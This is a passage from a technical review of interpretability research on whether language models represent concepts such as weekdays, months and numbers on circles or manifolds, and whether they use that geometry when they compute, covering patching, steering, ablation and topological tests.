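They also measured how strongly the model reacts to small changes at each place on and around the ring. The Jacobian J is a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which coordinate i of the layer 28 activation changes with coordinate j of the layer 2 activation. Its overall size,

‖J‖ = √( Σ Jᵢⱼ² )

measures sensitivity without favouring any direction.

Low sensitivity is supposed to mark places where real activations occur. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this, because artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder directions lacked the plateaus of low sensitivity found around real ones. If the model processed every point on the ring like a real activation, sensitivity should be low all the way round. Gupta and colleagues instead found seven minima, one at each weekday. The low regions extended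 inward and outward from the ring like spokes, so they were not an artifact of the fitted curve.

The size of the effect depends heavily on direction and model. The table gives sensitivity between the days divided by sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
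| Random, at right angles to the space of the means | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios in the first row mostly reflect the steps, because the output has to change from Monday's to Tuesday's somewhere along the arc and does so in the middle. The other rows are better evidence of whether the arcs pass through regions unfamiliar to the models. The contrast in those rows is modest in two models and absent in GPT-2 XL.

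The seven weekday tokens in the output vocabulary could also produce a sevenfold pattern. To check this, Gupta and colleagues set the probability of every weekday token to zero and recomputed the output. The pattern became much weaker but didn't disappear. It also appeared in random sets of other tokens, and the tokens that followed it most closely were no more similar to the weekday names than random tokens were. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus or how reliably low sensitivity identifies real activations, which limits how much this map can show about discrete states.

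### What time is it between Wednesday and Thursday?

Their tests with actual inputs are more direct. To test the time of day, they used sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", covering 22 clock hours and all seven days. The first principal component of the activations at the weekday's token mostly separated the hours, and the second and third showed the weekday ring. The model does represent the time, but 99.8% of the variation among the hourly means lay outside the weekday plane. A plot of that plane alone, like the one by Engels and colleagues, omits nearly all of that variation.

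The small remainder did shift in the expected direction, with early times moving towards the previous day and late times towards the next. If the ring ran steadily through the week, with each day's mean at noon, a time near midnight should lie about 26 degrees from that mean. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Engels and colleagues had used Mistral at layer 30, so this isn't an exact replication, but it adds the control that their test lacked.

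Even a small shift could matter if later layers use it. Gupta and colleagues therefore used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time and computed the average predicted hour. Then they moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. Halfway would correspond to 12 hours if the arc represented time.

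The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. The researchers also took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that runs along the ring, and applied the rest at the same length. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. A random direction had almost no effect. So an intervention of this size could change the predicted time, but not when applied along the ring. This is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that the arcs represent time of day.

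### Usually on Monday, sometimes on Thursday

The arcs could still represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", ranging from complete confidence in one day, through an even split, to complete confidence in another. If positions along the arcs represented uncertainty, an even split should put the activation in the arc between the two days.

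The activations instead moved inward along one day's spoke. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43 when the prompts were evenly split, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. As the prompts increasingly favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outward again. Averaging the activations over evenly split prompts would have been misleading, because if half the points were near Monday and half near Thursday, their mean would lie between the two, where there may be no activations.

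This result is less secure than the one for clock times. When uncertainty was expressed in five other ways, the two clusters were distinct for days two or three apart, but neighbouring days, which matter most for the arcs, were too close to separate cleanly. The researchers also took these activations at the final full stop, but the ring is clearest at the weekday's own token and, in ordinary text, shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens.

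### Weekdays in ordinary text

Other concepts may fill the arcs, and nobody can test every candidate. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They fitted the weekday plane to about a third of the excerpts and projected the rest onto it.

The result looks at first like good evidence for a continuum. Activations for the same day scattered around their mean by 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart, so points from different days overlapped and many lay in the gaps.

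The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. Measured as variance, the scatter fell by about 87%. If the context had moved each day independently, the variance would have fallen by only a seventh. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days together, as in the additive model of templates. Subtracting the mean wouldn't have hidden a rotation around the ring, because a rotation moves days on opposite sides in opposite directions.

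The test misses context that comes after the weekday. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday evening", where the activation at "Monday" can't reflect "evening". If the model places these later tokens between the days, activations at the weekday's token won't show it.

The results make a continuous weekday ring unlikely in Llama, though they don't show that the circular arrangement is spurious. Gupta and colleagues stress that they studied only one concept, which has seven separate values. Seven states are a natural finding for such a concept, so the results are a poor basis for conclusions about continuous ones such as temperature or colour.

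### Quantities with real values in between

With images, researchers can create the intermediate inputs directly. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) used sequences of 11 images in which yellow turned into red through orange, a line grew into a square, or a standing man tilted until he was lying down. In a model that processes images and language, the intermediate images also had intermediate representations. Training on words could have collapsed these representations into two groups, but apparently didn't. The representations followed a straight path in the plane of the two end concepts, which supports a continuum but not a curve.

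*The Shape of Beliefs* offers a better example from language models. The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. Its internal estimate of the mean could take any value, because a list can have a mean of 500, 510 or anything in between.

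The researchers recorded the activation at the comma before the next number, for nine means from 300 to 700. PCA showed the nine groups along a curved line. Changing the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 500 gave another curve.

They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along, it could predict numbers around 500, or it could hedge between numbers around 300 and numbers around 700. The average prediction is 500 either way, but an equal mixture of the two distributions has a standard deviation of

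√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224

Along the fitted curve, the spread stayed close to 100 while the mean moved. Along the straight line between the two endpoints, the spread became much larger. The weekday experiments have no equally clear way to tell an intermediate value from a mixture.

However, like the weekday spline, the curve passes through the measured average for the target value, here 500. A better test of the points between measured averages would be to steer to 475, which lies between two measured groups, and compare the result with real lists that average 475.

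One of the study's other findings comes close to such a test. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise each of the nine means, and reported that they could estimate the probe direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400. An independent reproduction in May 2026 recovered the curves, the matching output distributions and the advantage of steering along the curve. The probe estimates bear most directly on intermediate values, but they are the least secure result, because the estimated directions resembled the trained ones much less than in the original, even when the reproduction used the original code. The reproduction also found that a reported drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer disappeared when it trained the probes with a different optimiser.

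The model also leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100 when it changes its estimate, passing through states of high uncertainty. When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. Points on the curve can still represent intermediate means even if the model doesn't pass through them during such a change.

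A continuum is more plausible here than for weekdays because the model can receive inputs for every intermediate value. This is also roughly true of the character counts in line breaking, where 150 values lie close together. But the evidence on beliefs comes from lists of numbers, and the researchers caution against extending it to ordinary language.

### Estimating the number of dimensions

Several mathematical tests look for manifold structure without a plot. One estimates the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move within a set of points. In a set of dimension D, the number of neighbours within a small radius r grows as r^D. The distances to the nearest neighbours therefore indicate D. If Tᵢ is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, the standard estimate from k neighbours is

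D = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(Tₖ/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹

with the sum running from i = 1 to k − 1. TwoNN, a popular version, uses only the two nearest neighbours.

Seven class means are too few to estimate intrinsic dimension. On a perfect heptagon, each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the TwoNN estimator divides by zero. Using three to six neighbours gives estimates between 1.7 and 2.5, although a circle has dimension one. Thousands of individual activations provide enough points, but the nearest neighbours of a "Monday" activation are usually other "Monday" activations, so the estimate mostly describes variation between sentences instead of the arrangement of the days.

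Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimators give values far below the true dimension when it is high, even with plenty of data. They also prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L. Points within distance r of a given point then land within L·r of its image, so at least as much of the data lies within L·r of the image as lay within r of the original point. As r shrinks, the share of data near the image therefore can't fall faster than the share near the original point, which it would have to do if the dimension had increased.

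Published estimates of dimension nevertheless tend to rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer found this in image networks and in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which they tested on 10,000 pieces of text from Wikipedia. They conclude that such estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms.

The conclusion is convincing for image networks, where each layer computes its representation from the previous layer's entire representation. It needs a qualification for language models, because the estimates use only the last token's activation, and attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The last token's activations can therefore gain dimensions from layer to layer without contradicting the theorem, which would apply to all the tokens together.

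### A test that token vectors fail

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) turned the same relation between radius and number of neighbours into a statistical test for token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. For each token, they counted the others within radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. Near a point on a smooth manifold, this should give a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold, and if the slope increases, it is also evidence against a fibre bundle, a looser structure that can have extra dimensions at small scales.

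| Model | Tokens tested | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.001, which would produce about 32 false positives among Mistral's tokens by chance, so the counts are weak evidence unless they already include a correction for the number of tokens. But the smallest p-values, adjusted for multiple testing, were 3 × 10⁻⁷ or lower in every model, and a single true violation is enough to show that the whole set is not a smooth manifold. The local dimension also varied widely, with the middle half of Mistral's estimates ranging from 9 to 220 at smaller radii.

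The test applies only up to a certain radius, which depends on how sharply the manifold bends. Robinson and colleagues chose that radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, so a manifold with very tight bends could also fail. The test can't confirm that there is a manifold, and when it rejects one, it doesn't identify what the structure is instead.

This result has little bearing on the weekday ring. A vocabulary can be irregular as a whole while one concept's activations lie on a smooth curve, and the test concerns vectors that the model hasn't yet processed in context. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities carry through to the output of a "generic" transformer, but a trained transformer need not be generic in their sense. One also couldn't run the test on the seven class means, because the number of neighbours around each point of a heptagon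 changes at only three radii.

### Finding loops without a plot

Persistent homology looks for loops directly. It connects every pair of points closer than a certain distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all connected, and repeats this as the distance grows. *TIPS* (2026) applies the method to the tokens of a question and distinguishes separate pieces (H₀) from loops (H₁). A loop appears when the connections form a closed ring and disappears when triangles fill it. Loops that last over a wide range of distances count as structure, and short-lived ones count as noise.

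The method uses distances in the full space, so it can be used to answer the objection that the circle is an artifact of PCA. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) uses it this way. As a small network learned arithmetic modulo 97, the longest-lived loop suddenly began to persist over a much wider range of distances. The paper presents this as proof that the circle in its PCA plots is real.

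A loop in the full space still needn't be a flat ring. For seven points, the distances given earlier for three arrangements lead to different results:

| Arrangement | Loop appears at | Loop disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Equidistant points | never | never |
| Closed random walk | 1 | 1.41 |
| Flat ring | 1 | 2.25 |

Distances are in units of the distance between neighbours, and the random walk is represented by its average distances. A long-lived loop therefore favours the ring, but seven noisy means may be too few to distinguish 1.41 from 2.25 reliably. *Context Is King* (2026) studies rings of 7 to 12 concepts and uses persistent homology only as a supporting check, because so few points give few features. By contrast, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses 250 activations at a time and repeats the calculation on 64 random subsets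 of 160.

Larger samples also make it possible to compare the loops with those in random data. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) did this for the gene representations of scGPT, a model of cell biology, and found more loop structure in 11 of 12 layers than in its null data. This is evidence that the loops exist, but it doesn't show what they represent.

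The distance at which a loop appears is better evidence of whether the space between the points is occupied than the range of distances over which the loop persists. Seven tight clusters on a ring of radius one form a loop only once the connections are long enough to bridge the gaps, at about 0.87. A hundred points spread evenly around the same ring form one at 0.06. With only the seven means, these cases look the same, because the method itself bridges the gaps. With individual activations, variation between sentences adds distance in thousands of other directions. One would first have to remove that variation, as Gupta and colleagues did by subtracting the context's mean.

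Concepts with real intermediate values allow a simpler check that works with few points. For three neighbouring values, it measures how far the middle activation lies from the midpoint of the other two, divided by the distance between neighbours. On a circle with n evenly spaced points, this ratio is sin(π/n), which is 0.43 for 7 points and 0.03 for 100. On any smooth curve, it shrinks as the values get closer together. In a random walk with perpendicular steps, it stays at 0.71 however many values one adds. Researchers could run this check on temperatures or the means of number lists, where they can always add another value, but not on weekdays, because no day falls between Monday and Tuesday.

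## Does the model use the shape when it computes?

A model's activations for the months can form a clean ring even if the model doesn't use the ring to answer questions about months. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to all 144 questions of the form "What month is four months after October?" A probe could read the month from its activations, and overwriting October's activation with May's would change the answer. Both tests would work just as well if the twelve months were scattered at random, because a lookup table needs only twelve distinguishable points. The ring matters to the computation only if the model performs an operation that depends on the arrangement, such as rotating October's position by a third of a circle.

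Evidence that a quantity can be read from a model's activations, or that changing it changes the output, doesn't show how the model computes. The month experiment by Engels and colleagues didn't determine whether the model moves around the ring or converts the month to a number and adds.

### Four months after October

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by addition. To find the month four months after October, it treats October as 10, computes 10 + 4 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, using the same machinery as for weekdays, hours and plain additions such as "10 + 4 =".

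They located the sum with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for the part of an activation that carries one chosen variable. Take two prompts, "two months after April" and "six months after October", with activations h₁ and h₂ at the same layer and token. DAS replaces h₁ by

h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions. This copies the second prompt's values along those directions, an operation called patching, and leaves the rest of h₁ alone. If the directions carry the starting month, the model should now answer "December", two months after October. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the swap gives the expected answers as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others.

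Layer 18 has an attention step followed by an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately through thousands of units called neurons. Just before the MLP, swapping the starting month using eight directions worked 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months using another eight worked 98% of the time. Just after the MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the whole answer worked 85% of the time. The same change happened at this MLP in the other tasks.

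A rotation would require a circle for the answer there, so Feucht and colleagues looked for one with the method of Engels and colleagues. They found a circle at the token for the starting month, but at the last token it didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence against a rotation by itself, because the method searches only the top five principal components and could miss a circle in later ones.

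The patching experiments are much stronger, because the two explanations predict different results.

| Test | Rotation on a 12-month circle | Addition, then conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose sum exceeds 12 | no harder than the rest | harder | 100% correct up to 12, 68% from 13 to 24 |
| Patch month questions with sums 3 and 15 into an addition | same output, since both mean March | 3 and 15 | different numbers, mostly the expected sums |
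| Patch "6 + 8 =" into a month question | no clear prediction | February | February, about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly |

The middle row is decisive because 3 and 15 are the same point on a 12-month circle, so no later step could recover the difference. After patching from months into additions, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting an odd pattern in which it answered 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, where the addition had worked but the conversion to a month had failed. The first row is weaker evidence because questions with large sums may also be rarer in training text.

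### Twenty-eight neurons

The month circle didn't do the sum, but other circles did. Llama represents a number s on several circles at once, with the coordinates

( cos(2πs/T), sin(2πs/T) )

for the periods T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These pairs are called Fourier features. On the circle with period 10, 14 lies at the same place as 4, and on the circle with period 2 it lies with the even numbers. None of the circles has a period of 7, 12 or 24.

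To find the neurons that compute the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the answer subspace for addition. They set the threshold by eye, and 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Each responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the matching period. Switching neurons off gave these accuracies, for offsets of up to one full cycle:

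| Task | Normal | Only the 28 left in layer 18's MLP | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The second column of figures makes this much more convincing than an ordinary ablation. Damaging almost any important part of a model lowers accuracy, but here the researchers removed more than 99% of the layer's neurons and lost little accuracy.

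Neurons in this kind of MLP multiply two weighted sums of the activation, and in about 17 of the 28, one sum mostly reads the starting point and the other mostly reads the offset. An idealised version shows why multiplication is useful. Let α and β be the angles of the two numbers on one circle, and let a neuron compute

cos(α − p) · cos(β − q) = ½ cos(α + β − p − q) + ½ cos(α − β − p + q)

If each neuron writes in the direction with angle p + q, and there are many neurons with evenly spread p and q, the last terms cancel. The outputs then add up to a vector with angle α + β, which is the sum on that circle. The real neurons are fewer and less regular, but their outputs still add up to roughly the right angle. This calculation works because the numbers lie on circles, so it is evidence that the model uses the shape.

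A smaller experiment supports the same interpretation. Two of the neurons belong to the circle with period 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Switching off just these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This particular error would be unlikely if the neurons only helped with months in general.

Steering gave weaker evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on plain additions, then used them to set a new sum in month, weekday and hour questions. On average the answers changed to match the new sum, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold, and the answers to some prompts hardly changed. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a company post about the study, concludes that "the proof is in the steering" and mentions the enlargement in a footnote. An activation far outside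 its normal range can affect the output in ways that it doesn't within that range. The neuron evidence therefore supports the post's conclusion better than the steering does.

Weekdays fit the account less well. The expected sums came out four too high when the researchers counted Monday as 1, while steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They call this part messy. Llama mainly uses periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and these can't separate a sum of 4 from a sum of 14, which fall on different days. Yet the model answered 95% of weekday questions correctly when the sum was at most 7, and 88% when it was between 8 and 14, so it must use something else to tell such sums apart.

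The study covers one model and questions that count forwards. It also doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February, so the model may still use the month circle for that step, or to identify October before the addition. That would fit the earlier result that editing the circle at the month's own token changes the answer.

### The same circles, two algorithms

Results from small networks had already given a reason not to infer a model's algorithm from a circular representation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed at a constant, so it averaged its inputs. Both learned to place the numbers on circles in their input vectors, so a PCA plot of those vectors would have suggested that both used the same method.

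An earlier study had described one method, the Clock, which adds the angles of the two numbers. The score for a candidate answer c is then

cos( w(a + b − c) )

where w is the angle between successive numbers. Adding angles requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can provide. The network with constant attention appeared to use another method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint of the two positions,

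cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. The direction of the midpoint gives the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos( w(a + b − c) )

On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza should therefore fail on nearly opposite numbers, while the accuracy of one that uses the Clock shouldn't depend on how far apart the numbers are.

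Zhong and colleagues tested whether the model uses the shape by keeping one circle at a time and deleting the rest of the input vectors. In the network with constant attention, accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, while in the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. For single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

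The network with constant attention also had circles that it barely used. Three of its circles gave 99.7% accuracy by themselves. Three others were just as visible in the input vectors but gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these three had helped early in training and remained after the network stopped relying on them.

Later work disputes that the two networks differ as much as this. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained networks and ran PCA on the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency. Both gave a filled disc, the shape expected from the Pizza, and two components held over 99% of the variance. The reason is simple if each neuron receives

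cos(α + p) + cos(β + p) = cos p · (cos α + cos β) − sin p · (sin α + sin β)

with the same shift p for both numbers. All the neurons then depend on just two quantities, the coordinates of the added positions. A Clock would need a ring at this stage, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that it doesn't arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both networks as versions of one method, which combines approximate remainders, though it grants that they differ in detail.

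The new analysis casts doubt on describing these two networks as "two algorithms". But the difference in outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured remains, so the disagreement is partly about how similar two computations must be to count as one algorithm. The general warning also still applies, because a circle in the input vectors doesn't determine the shape that forms in the next layer. In a third design, which receives the two input vectors side by side instead of added, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), whereas the other two designs had a disc.

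### A direction that works only when someone pushes it

DAS and similar methods search for whatever direction changes the output, and this creates a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only the third number affects the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

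For x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from x = 5 along the diagonal between the first two directions changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch doesn't change the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, variation in the disconnected first direction activates the dormant second one. Copying both of the first two numbers in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so patching one direction in this plane has an effect that patching the whole plane doesn't.

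Makelov and colleagues found the same sign in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", and the model partly relies on a signal for which name came first to predict it. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared after patching. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

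| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

Without the part that the next matrix maps to zero, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion and consider residual stream patches less prone to the problem.

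In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that even the third hidden number of the tiny network, which plainly carries the input, fails the test, because removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only 20% of the effect. They also regard 4% of answers flipped as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues had defended counting partial effects because several components may each contribute part of a signal. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise another experiment for training a direction on a single pair of facts without testing it on others.

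The reply shows that this test alone isn't enough to reject a direction. But we still can't infer the model's normal computation from a successful patch, and Wu and colleagues ask for high success rates on held-out examples. Feucht and colleagues met both conditions for months and weekdays, and worked in the residual stream. Their neuron ablations add evidence that doesn't depend on patching. (Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both papers.)

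### Controls for causal tests

An edit should have a larger effect than a random edit of the same length, but this comparison is easy to pass. The noise test by Tiblias and colleagues passed it without showing anything about a circle. A harder comparison uses directions in which the activations naturally vary a lot, or a subspace of the same size that encodes some other property of the prompt.

The layer matters too, because an edit near the output mostly sets the answer directly, as in the layer 28 steering that Gupta and colleagues compared with steering at layer 2. A late edit can also miss an intermediate step. In the hours task, when Feucht and colleagues patched hour questions into additions at intermediate layers, the model gave the sum before conversion, such as 26 for four hours after 22:00. When they patched too late, it gave the finished hour.

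For steering along a curve, the fair rival is the chain of straight segments through the same class means, not the single straight line that Wurgaft and colleagues used. But on a ring of radius one with n evenly spaced points, the curve and the chain are never further apart than

1 − cos(π/n)

which is 0.10 for weekdays, 0.03 for months and 0.0005 for a hundred values. A steering experiment can hardly detect such a difference. It is more useful to test how the model responds when one changes the angle and the radius separately, or to examine the weights that read the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

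Ablation tests whether the model needs a subspace. If accuracy falls, the model needed some information there, but accuracy would fall just as much if the model used that information as a lookup table and ignored its shape. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have been using the subspace. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models often run several mechanisms in parallel, any of which may be enough on its own. Removing the subspace in one run and everything else at that layer in another is more informative than either test alone.

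Another test is to force the activations onto the proposed shape and compare the effect with that of other shapes. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) does this for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an older open model. They fitted a helix made of a straight line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and patched in its value for the first number of a problem. They then measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. The main alternatives, the top nine principal components and a polynomial with nine terms, have as many dimensions as the helix.

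| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserved more of the information the model uses than the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) did. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. For multiplication and division, the principal components did better, which suggests that the model also uses structure outside the helix.

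Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the Clock algorithm, partly because a helix for a + b fits the last token's activations well. That fit is stronger evidence that the models represent the sum on a helix than that they compute it with the Clock, because a model that stores numbers on a helix should put the sum on one whatever method it used to add.

A prediction that only one algorithm makes is less likely to come true by accident, and testing one could also show whether Llama needs its month circle after the addition. If the circle in layers 22 to 25 turns 14 into February, erasing it there should ruin the answers to month questions but not to plain additions. Patching the sum from layer 18 into an addition should still give 14.
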